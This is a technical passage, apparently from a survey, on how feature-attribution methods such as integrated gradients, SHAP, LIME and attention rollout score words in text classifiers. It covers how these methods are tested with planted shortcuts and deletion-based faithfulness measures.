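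Their own method, integrated gradients, averages the slope along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points replaces the integral, though a translation model needed up to 1,000. The tester can use completeness to check the calculation. If the scores do not add up to roughly F(x) − F(x′), the approximation needs more points.

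Methods that satisfy completeness can still divide the same total attribution differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function min(x₁, x₂), where both inputs start at 0 and x₁ rises to 1 and x₂ to 3. Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to x₁, the input that limits the output, while Shapley values assign 0.5 to each input. Both results satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between them somewhat subjective.

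Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. If v(S) is the output when the classifier sees only the words in S, then

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S of other words. This is the average change in output when word i joins, over every order in which the words could appear. Suppose a classifier gives 0 to an empty text, 1 to "good", −0.2 to "not" and −1 to "not good". "Good" adds 1 if it comes first and −0.8 if it comes after "not", so its Shapley value is 0.1. "Not" adds −0.2 or −2, which averages to −1.1. The scores correctly sum to −1, but "good" gets only 8% of the absolute total, because two large effects in opposite directions nearly cancel.

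For SHAP, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define v(S) as the expected output given the words in S. Computing this expectation exactly would require knowing which words tend to occur together, so most implementations assume that the hidden words are independent of the visible ones. The number of subsets is another obstacle, since a 20-word sentence has more than a million. Kernel SHAP runs the classifier on a sample of subsets and fits a linear model to the outputs, with the weight

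π(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)],

where C(n, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. The regression then recovers the Shapley values, exactly if it uses every subset and approximately if it uses a sample. For a ten-word text, a subset with one word has 70 times the weight of a subset with five, since the effect of a single word is clearest when almost everything else is absent or almost everything is present.

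Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, had earlier introduced LIME to help people decide whether to trust a prediction. It also removes random sets of words and fits a linear model g, by minimising

Σ_z π(z) (F(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²).

Here z is an altered text, D is its distance from the original, and σ is a width the user sets. Versions close to the original count most, and the weights of g become the scores. The method assumes that the classifier is roughly linear near the text. For readability, it scores at most K words and gives the others zero, so a small K can make attribution look more concentrated than it is. Lundberg and Lee show that with LIME's choice of π, the scores can violate completeness or consistency. Consistency means that a word's score never falls when a model changes so that the word contributes more. Comparing a classifier's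 scores before and after retraining depends on this property.

Both methods require a lot of computation for large models. *AtMan* (2023) puts the number of runs needed at several hundred thousand, which it considers impractical for large language models.

Attention scores are much cheaper. In a transformer, the type of network to which BERT belongs, each layer updates the representation of every word by mixing in information from the others, and the attention weights are the mixing proportions. The simplest score is the weight that a word gets in the last layer. By then, however, each representation already combines information from many words. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced, traces the mixing back to the input. For each layer l it averages the attention matrices into one matrix W_l, gives half the weight to the part of the signal that skips the attention step, and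 multiplies the results:

A_l = 0.5 W_l + 0.5 I, R = A_L A_{L−1} ⋯ A₁.

Here, I is the identity matrix and L is the number of layers. The scores are the row of R for the position that feeds the classifier.

On 2,000 sentences where a model had to predict whether a verb was singular or plural, rollout had a rank correlation of 0.71 with word-deletion scores, compared with 0.29 for last-layer attention. Rollout's advantage almost disappeared for a sentiment classifier, whose input gradients had a correlation of 0.13 with rollout and 0.09 with raw attention. More fundamentally, rollout ignores the output, so it would give the same scores to a positive and a negative prediction and cannot show which label a word supports. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the hidden representations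 change.

### Baselines, masks and word pieces

Every method except attention compares the text, at least implicitly, with a version that has words missing. For integrated gradients on text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline of all-zero embeddings and advise checking that its output is near zero. If a sentiment classifier already leans positive on the baseline, the scores explain only the difference between that output and the prediction. No real text has all-zero embeddings, so the classifier's output there may not be meaningful. Another option is to average over several baselines. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that the scores then sum to F(x) minus the mean baseline output.

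The choice of baseline affects SHAP scores even for a linear model. Lundberg and Lee show that if features are independent, the score of feature i is wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), where wᵢ is its weight and E[xᵢ] its average over the background texts. Suppose "film" has a weight of 0.1 and occurs in 60% of reviews. Its score is 0.04 in a review that contains it and −0.06 in one that doesn't. If hidden words count as absent instead, the scores are 0.1 and 0. A list of causal and spurious words can therefore get different totals from the same classifier, depending on how the SHAP software replaces hidden words.

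Word deletion raises a similar question, because leaving a gap or inserting an unknown-word marker creates a text unlike any in the training data. Letting a language model fill the gap makes the text more natural, but the model often guesses the original word. *Double Trouble* (2021) reports that BERT did this in about 49% of cases for film-review sentences, and more often for two other datasets. When this happens, the text stays the same, and the word's score shrinks toward zero however much the classifier uses it.

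Gradient methods score every number in a token's embedding, and the tester has to combine these scores into one per token. Adding them preserves the sign and completeness. Taking the length of the vector of scores (the square root of the sum of squares) loses both, but *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini and colleagues, 2021) found that it was usually better at picking out tokens whose removal changes the prediction.

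Models like BERT split rare words into several tokens, so the tester also has to combine the scores of these pieces. If the two pieces of "Spielberg" score 0.5 and −0.2, their sum is 0.3, the sum of their absolute values is 0.7 and their mean is 0.15. It is safest to sum the signed scores before taking the absolute value, because this preserves completeness and doesn't inflate the scores of words with many pieces. This matters particularly for shortcuts, because many spurious words are names, which tokenisers tend to split.

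### Summaries over texts

Zhou and Zhu summarised their SHAP values by the mean absolute score, which shows the size of the contributions but not their direction. It would hide that "good" and "movie" have contributions of opposite sign in "Really good movie". A signed mean keeps the direction, but positive and negative contributions can cancel out across texts.

The attribution share of a set of words C is

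share(C) = Σ_{i in C} |φᵢ| / Σᵢ |φᵢ|.

Shares always add up to 1, which makes texts of different lengths and models of different scales easier to compare. But they don't show the overall size of the scores, and they depend on how many words are in the set. If 3 of a text's 20 words are causal, equal scores for every word would give the causal words a 15% share. A causal share of 30% is twice that, but it would be below the 50% expected if 10 of the 20 words were causal.

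Rank-based measures use only the order of the scores, not their size. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, used three of them to compare attributions with human rationales. AUC here measures how often a rationale word outranks a word outside the rationale. Recall at k is the fraction of the rationale words that are among the k highest-scoring words. Average precision is calculated by finding, for each rationale word, the fraction of rationale words among all words ranked at least as high, and then averaging these fractions.

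AUC can be high even when the top-ranked words are all outside the rationale, if rationale words are rare. For example, if the 5 rationale words in a 100-word review rank 6th to 10th by attribution, only 5 of the 95 other words rank above them, so AUC is 0.95. Average precision is 0.35, recall at 5 is zero and recall at 10 is 1. A heat-map of the top five words would show nothing from the rationale. Recall at k does not measure how words rank below the cut-off, and it cannot reach 1 if the rationale has more than k words.

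A rationale also differs from a list of causal words. In a positive review that praises the cast and calls the script dull, "dull" is a causal word but not a reason for the label. A classifier that responds correctly to "dull" could get a higher causal share and a lower AUC.

The choice of method can affect these measures more than the choice of classifier does. Ferreira and colleagues trained 15 sentiment classifiers in the ordinary way and computed AUC, for which chance is 50%, on the same film-review sentences with several methods. The average was 27.9% with attention rollout, 35.6% with last-layer attention, 50.7% with input times gradient and 59.0% with ALTI, a newer method that also accounts for the sizes of the vectors that attention combines. A tester using rollout would conclude that these classifiers rely less on the rationale than on other words, while a tester using ALTI would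 conclude that they rely on it slightly more. On full-length film reviews, last-layer attention gave 70.0% and input times gradient 58.1%, reversing their order. Part of such a gap may arise because some methods give certain words or positions higher scores regardless of the classifier. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) reports that even two configurations of one method can give different results. An AUC is therefore informative only when compared with another AUC from the same method, settings and texts.

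### Comparing models with different scales

As an example, a linear classifier with no intercept scores a review in which "wonderful" contributes 1.5 to the logit, "Spielberg" 0.6, "film" 0.1 and the other words nothing. Word deletion, input times gradient, integrated gradients and Shapley values all return exactly these numbers if a missing word counts as zero. The table compares this classifier with two altered versions.

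| | Original | All weights × 0.1 | Only "wonderful" × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of "wonderful" | 1.5 | 0.15 | 4.5 |
| Score of "Spielberg" | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| Score of "film" | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Share of "wonderful" | 68% | 68% | 87% |
| Share of "Spielberg" | 27% | 27% | 12% |
| Share of "film" | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| Probability of a positive label | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.99 |

Multiplying all weights by 0.1 cuts every absolute score to a tenth, and with it the mean absolute score over any set of texts. Every logit keeps its sign, so the classifier assigns the same label to every possible review and makes the same mistakes on bad Spielberg films. Removing "Spielberg" now moves the probability by about 0.015 instead of 0.07, but only because the classifier has become less confident about everything. The shares correctly stay the same, since the balance between the words has not changed. Someone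 who looked only at the absolute scores of the spurious words might instead report a 90% reduction in reliance on them.

In the last column, the shares are misleading. The share of "Spielberg" drops from 27% to 12%, but the name adds as much to the logit as before. In a review without "wonderful", this classifier would treat the name exactly as the original does.

Comparing the absolute scores of two models therefore requires a check of scale. The simplest check is to report the average size of each model's log odds alongside the absolute scores of the causal and spurious words. If all three fall by the same factor, the model has only become less confident. Zhou and Zhu's retraining cut the mean absolute SHAP value on spurious comments by a factor of about 8.6. Retraining a last layer can easily change the scale of the logits, so this drop is evidence of a shift away from spurious features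 only to the extent that the scores of the causal comments fell less.

The gradients of two neural networks can differ by more than a single factor, so dividing by an overall scale cannot always correct for the difference. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) proves that for any two-label classifier there is another that predicts the same labels but has arbitrarily different gradients everywhere except very close to the boundary between the labels.

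### Variation between training runs

Retraining a network with a different random seed usually changes its attributions, even if its accuracy stays the same. Zafar and colleagues trained pairs of classifiers with the same pretrained encoder, data and settings but different random starting values in the added layers. They used four datasets and four encoders, and compared attributions only on texts that both classifiers gave the same label. For each text, they took the quarter of tokens with the highest scores in each model, and divided the number of tokens in both sets by the number in either. This overlap averaged 56% for integrated gradients, 65% for Kernel SHAP and 68% for plain gradients, whereas random scores would give about 14%. An overlap of 65% means the two models share about four-fifths of their top tokens.

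This agreement is less reassuring for gradient methods, because much of it may come from the encoder that the two trained classifiers share. When Zafar and colleagues compared a trained classifier with one whose added layers were still random, the overlap was 69% for plain gradients and 50% for integrated gradients. The overlap fell to 29% for Kernel SHAP, so Kernel SHAP's scores depended much more on what the classifier had learned.

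Other experiments found smaller effects. *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021) correlated the scores from two training runs and concluded that the starting values had only a limited effect. The results may differ partly because of the measure, since a correlation over all tokens can be high even when the top few change places. Scores for larger units can also be more consistent. In *More Than Words* (2021), sentence scores agreed better between two training runs than token scores did in 8 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

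How much the scores vary between training runs also depends on the task. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained 200 classifiers per task that differed only in their seed, then selected those with equivalent accuracy. They scored the words with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network one layer at a time, and correlated each model's scores with the average of the others. When one class always contained "John" and the other "James", the correlation was close to 1. When random words replaced "James", the second class had no word of its own and could be recognised only by the absence of "John". The correlation for that class fell to about 0.7, although the classifiers still had perfect accuracy. Its highest average scores tended to go to words at the start and end of the sentence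 and around the replaced word.

That result shows that any check that scores only the words in a text can miss words whose absence affects the prediction. If a classifier treats the absence of "Spielberg" as a sign of a poor film, the method has no word to highlight for this in a review that doesn't mention him.

Sampling also adds noise. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP repeatedly on the same trained model and input, changing the background sample each time. For one confidently rejected loan application, two runs had no feature in common among their top three. The usual distance between score vectors made the runs look more similar than their rankings were, so recall at a small k, though simple, is vulnerable to this noise. Their data were tables with 8 to 16 features, not texts, so the exact figures may not carry over. Rerunning a sampling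 method on the same model is still a useful precaution before attributing any difference to training.

In a comparison of two training methods, the sample size is the number of trained models, not the number of texts. Averaging over thousands of reviews removes much of the noise in individual heat-maps, but it doesn't remove differences between runs, such as one model relying on "Spielberg" more than another. If three ordinary runs give causal shares of 55%, 61% and 66%, a single run of a new method with 64% shows no gain. Ferreira and colleagues correlate the attributions of ordinary classifiers trained with different seeds, and use that level of agreement as the reference for judging whether a new training method has changed anything.

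### Attributions over training epochs

Instead of comparing finished models, a tester can follow the attributions of one model during training. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, computes them after every epoch, a full pass through the training data, on a fixed set of 500 validation texts. The method is input times gradient, and each token's score becomes its share of the text's absolute total. If aₜ(x) is the list of shares for text x after epoch t, the drift is

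Dₜ = average over x of [1 − ρ(aₜ(x), aₜ₋₁(x))],

where ρ is the rank correlation. A high value means that the order of the tokens is still changing. The Reasoning Stabilization Point is the first epoch at which the average drift over a short window falls to a threshold or below. The window was two epochs long, and the threshold was the median drift of the whole run.

Dhayalkar trained two small transformers, DistilBERT and MiniLM, for five epochs to classify sentiment and to judge whether a sentence answers a question, with three seeds each. Drift fell early, and the stabilization point was epoch 3 in every run. Accuracy then rose by at most 1.8 percentage points. Dhayalkar takes this as evidence that attributions stabilize before accuracy peaks or at the same time.

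The uniform result follows largely from the definition. Five epochs give four drift values, D₂ to D₅. If they fall steadily, their median is the average of D₃ and D₄, which is also the average over the window that starts at epoch 3. The condition is then met at epoch 3 but not at epoch 2, whatever the model or the data. Finding out when attributions settle would require a longer run with a threshold fixed in advance.

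In a second experiment, which is closer to a check on causal words, Dhayalkar planted a shortcut by starting 80% of the training texts with an artificial token that matched the label. The validation texts did not contain the token. The token's share of attribution, measured on 200 training texts that contained it, peaked near epoch 3 in the run that Dhayalkar plots, while validation accuracy stayed high. Attribution shares can thus draw attention to a shortcut that validation accuracy alone does not reveal. The shortcut did lower peak accuracy by 1.3 to 4.4 points, but a developer would notice this only by comparing with runs that lacked the shortcut.

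Low drift alone doesn't show which words a classifier uses, because attributions can settle on a shortcut as easily as on causal words. Dhayalkar suggests that stopping training near the stabilization point might make a classifier more robust, but reports no test on data from outside the training distribution. Plotting the share of attribution on a known set of words is more useful to a tester, since it shows both where the attribution falls and whether it is still changing.

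## Testing the attribution method on models with a known shortcut

Four common attribution methods scored the token "eastwood" differently in a film-review sentence that a BERT classifier had labelled. Plain gradients gave it the highest score in the sentence, LIME and input times gradient the lowest, and integrated gradients one in between. A developer who suspects that the classifier relies on famous names learns nothing from these scores, because nobody knows how much the classifier used the name. Jasmijn Bastings and colleagues at Google Research give this example in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* and propose first testing the methods on models in which the tester has planted a shortcut. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, recommends the same procedure because it provides a known answer about what the model relies on, which human rationales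 alone cannot provide.

### The control test

The procedure has six steps.

1. The tester chooses a type of shortcut, such as a single token that determines the label.
2. The tester copies texts from a real dataset, inserts the shortcut at random positions and sets each label to the one the shortcut dictates, whatever the text says. Bastings and colleagues added enough of these texts to make each dataset 20% larger. They also built a test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
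3. The tester trains one model on the enlarged dataset and a second model of the same architecture on the original. Both should do about equally well on ordinary texts.
4. Both models label the shortcut test set. The first should get nearly everything right and the second about half. The second result rules out the possibility that other words in those texts give the label away.
5. The tester runs the attribution method on the first model and ranks the tokens of each test text by score.
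6. The tester checks whether the shortcut tokens are at the top.

Step 4 confirms that the model relies on the shortcut by testing its behaviour, without using attribution. In Bastings and colleagues' experiments, every model trained with a shortcut reached at least 99.7% accuracy on the shortcut texts, compared with 50% for every model trained without one. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 percentage points on average.

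They planted three types of shortcut in two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. With a single-token shortcut, "#0" or "#1" gives the label. With a token in context, "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if another special token occurs in the text. With an ordered pair, both tokens occur and whichever comes first gives the label. The two-token types imitate shortcuts such as "3 out of 10" in a film review, where "3" means nothing by itself. For these types, they also inserted single shortcut tokens into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that the model would not treat every text with an unusual token as a special case.

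Each method received two scores, precision at k and mean rank. For a shortcut of k tokens, precision at k is the average fraction of those tokens that are among the k highest-scoring tokens. Mean rank is how far down the ranking one has to read, on average, to find all the shortcut tokens. The best possible mean rank is 1 for a single token and 2 for a pair.

### Disagreement between settings of one method

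The table gives precision at k on review sentences for BERT and an LSTM. For integrated gradients, the explained output is the logit.

| Method and setting | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, mean of the vector | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
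| Input times gradient | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of mask or unknown-word tokens | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Gradients on BERT find a single-token shortcut almost every time or less than half the time, depending on how the tester reduces each token's gradient vector to one number. Taking the mean lets positive and negative entries cancel. Bastings and colleagues think this cancellation explains why another team, which used means, reported only 12 to 13% precision for single-token shortcuts in the same kind of sentences. For integrated gradients on BERT, raising the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 changed little, but switching the baseline from zeros to mask tokens raised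 single-token precision from 29% to 71%. With the mask baseline, explaining the probability instead of the logit lowered precision to 48%.

A precision of 0.5 on a two-token shortcut can mean that the method always finds one token and misses the other. Mean rank shows how far down the ranking the missed token is. For the LSTM on toxic comments with an ordered-pair shortcut, the gradient's length and its mean had similar precision, 0.56 and 0.60, but finding both tokens took 13 places in the ranking with the length and 21 with the mean.

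Bastings and colleagues recommended gradient length for checking whether a simple combination of tokens determines the output of a BERT classifier. The evidence for this is strong but narrow. Each figure comes from a single training run, and gradient length does not show which label a word supports. The LSTM figures also show that the recommendation can't be assumed to hold for other architectures. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) proposes a newer method worth testing, head-based token attribution, which first picks out the attention heads that matter for a prediction and then divides their output among the input tokens. The paper compares this method with integrated gradients and LIME as a detector of shortcuts.

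### Leaving the model no other clue

Planting a cue tells us what the correct attribution is only if the model could not have predicted the label some other way. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted photographs of birds onto sky and of dogs onto bamboo forest. A network trained on these images scored 97% on backgrounds with no animal, so they concluded that a correct attribution would credit only the background. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) trained a network on the same images and found that it did well on backgrounds alone, on animals alone and on both together. An attribution that gave the animal some credit could therefore have been correct.

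Their remedy is to randomly change some labels before planting a feature. With two labels, they keep each one with probability r and flip it otherwise. A model that ignores the planted feature then has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). At r = 0.5, the original features carry no information about the labels, so any model that scores well above 50% on a large test set must be using the planted feature, and nearly all of the attribution should fall on it.

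Zhou and colleagues gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. An LSTM with an attention layer learned to predict the labels with over 97% accuracy. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, so attention barely distinguished the only informative words from the rest. One likely reason is that the network can get an article's information from the hidden state of the word next to it.

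In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, and the articles in the other half were all "a" or all "the" at random. When the informative articles came first, the first model trained put all its attention on them. That run alone would have made attention look much more reliable than it did after ten more. The pattern did not hold across the additional runs, and some models put more attention on the uninformative articles than they would have at random.

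Zhou and colleagues also tested rationale models, which select some words and then classify from those words alone. These models did far better at picking out the articles, but in the harder version some of them selected uninformative articles and left out informative ones. The design guarantees that unselected words can't affect the prediction, but some selected words may not affect it either.

In the image experiments, models learned to recognise planted changes such as watermarks or blurring. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of attribution on regions that covered 40% of the image. All the methods tested had trouble showing when a model relied on the absence of a feature. If only positive images carry a watermark, a model can use a missing watermark as a reason to answer "negative", but the heat-maps showed the presence of a watermark more reliably than its absence.

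The right answer is less exact when the original features still help, as they do in any real review. Let a(S) be the accuracy a classifier can reach using only the features in S, with M the planted features and O the original ones. Treating accuracy as the payoff, the Shapley value of M is

v(M) = ½ [a(M) − a(∅) + a(M ∪ O) − a(O)].

For a classifier with perfect accuracy, a(M) and a(M ∪ O) are 1, a(∅) is 0.5 and a(O) is at most r. The total attribution is 0.5, and the planted features' share of it is at least 1.5 − r. At r = 0.8, any share between 70% and 100% is acceptable. SHAP is meant to approximate Shapley values, but as r increased, it followed the expected decline only for watermarks and not for the other changes. Zhou and colleagues advise developers to do a "dry run" of their chosen method on models with known features before applying it to the model they care about.

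### Cues that the tester does not know about

In the bird and dog experiment, the heat-maps mostly showed the planted backgrounds. Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier and to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend it. With three attribution methods, the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 for the model that relied on backgrounds and 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model. Most participants noticed that the heat-maps highlighted the wrong part of the image, yet some still recommended the model. Participants more firmly rejected a model trained on wrong labels, but mainly because they saw its wrong predictions.

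These participants had heat-maps of images with the cue in them. In practice, a tester may have no such images and may not know what cue to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in hand and knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. To confirm that a model relied on a cue, they added the cue to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how often its prediction switched to the cue's class. A model counted as relying on the cue if its prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue.

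When the tag was visible and the tester knew about it, attribution worked fairly well. On the hand X-rays, the similarity between the heat-maps and an ideal map of the tag was 0.65 to 0.81, on a scale where two random images score close to zero. The blurred background was hard to detect even for a tester who knew about it. When the tester had only images without the cue, the heat-maps showed no conclusive sign that anything was wrong.

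The methods also raised false alarms. On X-rays with a tag, the similarity between normal models' heat-maps and the ideal map of the tag was 0.46 to 0.61, although those models did not rely on the tag. A high-contrast object can evidently attract attribution without affecting the prediction much. In a second user study, half of the 200 participants received a warning about possible spurious cues. Participants who saw heat-maps gave the defective model a median rating of 3 whether or not they had been warned. The model was rejected only by warned participants who used a different technique, which measures dependence on concepts that the user names.

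These results come from images, and a list of words is easier to inspect than a blurred background. But a tester with a list of suspected spurious words knows what to look for only when the shortcut is on that list. Otherwise, the tester has to notice the shortcut among all the other words in the heat-map.

### What the methods highlight when there is nothing to find

False alarms can also have a pattern. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained BERT and its successor ModernBERT on 20-token sequences with random labels. One dataset contained only full stops and commas, another a mixture of "table", "the" and full stops, and the third a shuffled set of distinct punctuation marks. There was nothing to learn, and the models performed at chance. Over ten training runs, Kamp and colleagues recorded which token in each text scored highest under each of six attribution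 methods. They then measured how unevenly these top tokens were spread across positions and token types, on a scale that starts at 0 for an even spread and approaches 1 as the spread becomes more lopsided.

Plain gradients had the strongest position bias in most combinations of model and dataset, with distances of up to 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT. On sequences of full stops and commas, ModernBERT's gradients strongly favoured the beginning. Integrated gradients spread their top scores more evenly over positions but favoured full stops over commas. ModernBERT had less position bias than BERT on two of the three datasets and the same on the third, but more lexical bias on all three.

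In the right setting, plain gradients also found nearly every planted shortcut in BERT. This is compatible with their bias toward the start of the text, because a token that fully determines the label can outweigh that bias. The bias becomes visible when no token matters much. In an ordinary review, where several words each matter a little, the bias could rank a name in the first few words above a more influential adjective later on.

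Kamp and colleagues attribute much of the bias to the methods, and the differences between methods applied to the same model support this. But the outputs of a model that performs at chance may still happen to depend on the first token, in which case a gradient that highlights this token could be faithful. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with an even spread measures the model's bias and the method's bias together.

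They repeated the check on a task that the models could learn, detecting whether a text states a causal relation. Each text had three sentences, and either all of them stated a causal relation or none did. Each trio appeared in all six orders, so the sentence with the strongest signal should have come first, second and third equally often. Both models scored above 0.98 on F1, a measure of accuracy. BERT's attributions still favored the last sentence, especially in texts without a causal relation. LIME on BERT highlighted mostly causal verbs such as "produce" and "weaken", while integrated gradients on ModernBERT also highlighted punctuation, determiners and topic words such as "temperature".

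### Scores based on deletion

Planting a shortcut means training another model. A cheaper and very common way to score faithfulness is to delete words from the texts of the existing model. Let f(x) be the probability of the label for text x, and let r be the words that the attribution method ranks highest. Then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone).

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the important words should weaken the prediction. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, because the important words alone should nearly reproduce the prediction.

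The linear classifier from earlier gets 1.5 of its logit from "wonderful", 0.6 from "Spielberg" and 0.1 from "film". If an attribution method picks "wonderful" as the top word, comprehensiveness is 0.23 and sufficiency is 0.08. If it picks "Spielberg", comprehensiveness is 0.07 and sufficiency is 0.25. Both scores correctly rank "wonderful" as the better answer.

These scores have two of the same weaknesses as attribution by word deletion. They can miss words whose effects overlap, as Zhou and colleagues point out, and the probability may drop only because the shortened text is strange. Kamp and colleagues also found that when models had learned nothing from the shuffled punctuation marks, both scores were close to zero for all six methods. The scores therefore did not show that plain gradients were far more biased than the other methods.

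Softer versions of both scores, which Zhao and Shan proposed in 2024, use the whole set of attributions instead of a few top words. Each attribution sᵢ must lie between 0 and 1. For soft sufficiency, the tester keeps word i with probability sᵢ and otherwise replaces its embedding with zeros. For soft comprehensiveness, the probability of keeping it is 1 − sᵢ. If Δ is the resulting change in the model's output probabilities and Δ₀ the change when every embedding is zero, then

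soft sufficiency = max(0, Δ₀ − Δ)/Δ₀

soft comprehensiveness = Δ/Δ₀.

In these versions, higher is better for both.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that the expected number of retained words is the sum of the attributions. A method with generally high scores therefore keeps more of the text, which usually brings the output closer to the original. They measured this on film reviews with Llama, a decoder-only language model, which generates text one token at a time. Random attributions kept 80 words on average, compared with 18 to 21 for four gradient-based methods. Their soft sufficiency was 0.132, compared with about 0.087 for the gradient-based methods. By this measure, random attributions did better than all six established methods in the comparison.

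Their correction raises every attribution to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π:

(1/m) Σ sᵢ^α = π,

where m is the number of words. For example, attributions of 0.81, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.01 keep about one word out of four. With α = ½ they become 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, which keep 1.6 words on average without changing the order. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and use the area under the resulting curve.

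With this correction, random attributions had the lowest average soft sufficiency of all nine methods, for both Llama and another language model, Mistral. But on short film-review sentences, they still ranked first on comprehensiveness for one model and second for the other. Huang and Chan report that methods generally beat random attributions only when more than half of the words stayed in the text. They don't know whether this is because the models need context or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order. Their correction makes the comparison between methods fairer, but the test still uses zeroed embeddings that no real text would produce. A published faithfulness score of this kind should at least be reported with the score of random attributions for the same amount of retained text.

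### SHAP scores for internal features

Recent work also applies attribution to features inside a language model. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested SHAP this way on GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the model's internal activity as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. They trained simple classifiers to predict the sentiment of review sentences from these features and scored each feature with SHAP. To measure a feature's actual effect, they switched it off or strengthened it and recorded how much this changed how likely GPT-2 was to predict "wonderful" rather than "awful" as the next word.

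When the classifier was a small neural network, the rankings from SHAP, integrated gradients and a version of input times gradient correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. None of the three predicted the direction of the effects. Agreement between several attribution methods is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right. The low correlations are only partial evidence against SHAP, because the scores explain the added classifier while the interventions measure GPT-2 itself, and the two may use the features differently.

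In a second test, which comes closer to planting a cue, Xie and Al-Moubayed either added a clause expressing a sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence that had one. They checked whether SHAP could pick out the features whose activity had changed. The AUC was 0.792 for added clauses but 0.520, barely above chance, for deleted words, even though GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletion pairs. Heat-maps similarly had trouble with missing watermarks, and Loncour and colleagues found unstable attributions when a class was recognisable only by the absence of "John".

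### From planted to natural shortcuts

Passing a control test shows only that a method can rank one kind of cue above ordinary words, in one setting and on one architecture. Even a small change to the cue can make the method fail. On full-length film reviews, input times gradient found the LSTM's single-token shortcut every time, but its precision was only 0.35 when the shortcut was a token in context. Someone who had tested only the single-token shortcut would have expected the method to work on the other one too.

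Natural shortcuts also differ from planted ones in other ways. The planted token always predicts the correct label, has no earlier meaning and appears at a random place in the text, whereas "Spielberg" goes with good reviews most of the time, has a meaning that the model learned in pretraining, and tends to appear near words like "director", which may receive part of the attribution. The classifier also uses the name in addition to "wonderful". A method that easily finds a token that determines the label alone may still misjudge a name that contributes a quarter of the logit. It may also give the same score to a word in two models that depend on it differently. Some shortcuts, such as sentence structure, are not words at all, and Bastings and colleagues observe that a reader would struggle to recognise a classifier's reliance on sentence structure from a dozen highlighted tokens.

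The model in the control test also differs from the model under examination in its training data and usually its random seed, and either difference can change the attributions.

A tester can make the control more realistic by planting an existing surname that matches the label in 80% of texts, and by training several models with different seeds. Running the method on texts that contain the surname, using models trained without the shortcut, would show whether the method gives names high scores even when the model hasn't learned the shortcut. But when the surname only partly predicts the label and other words still help, the tester no longer knows what share of the attribution the surname should receive, and can only compare the surname's scores with how much the output changes when the surname is changed.

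A failed test is easier to interpret than a successful one. In one test, a single token fully determined BERT's output, but input times gradient ranked that token first in only 29% of review sentences. There is therefore little reason to trust a low score for "Spielberg" when the same setting is used on another BERT classifier.

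## Why the same attributions can fit different dependence on a word

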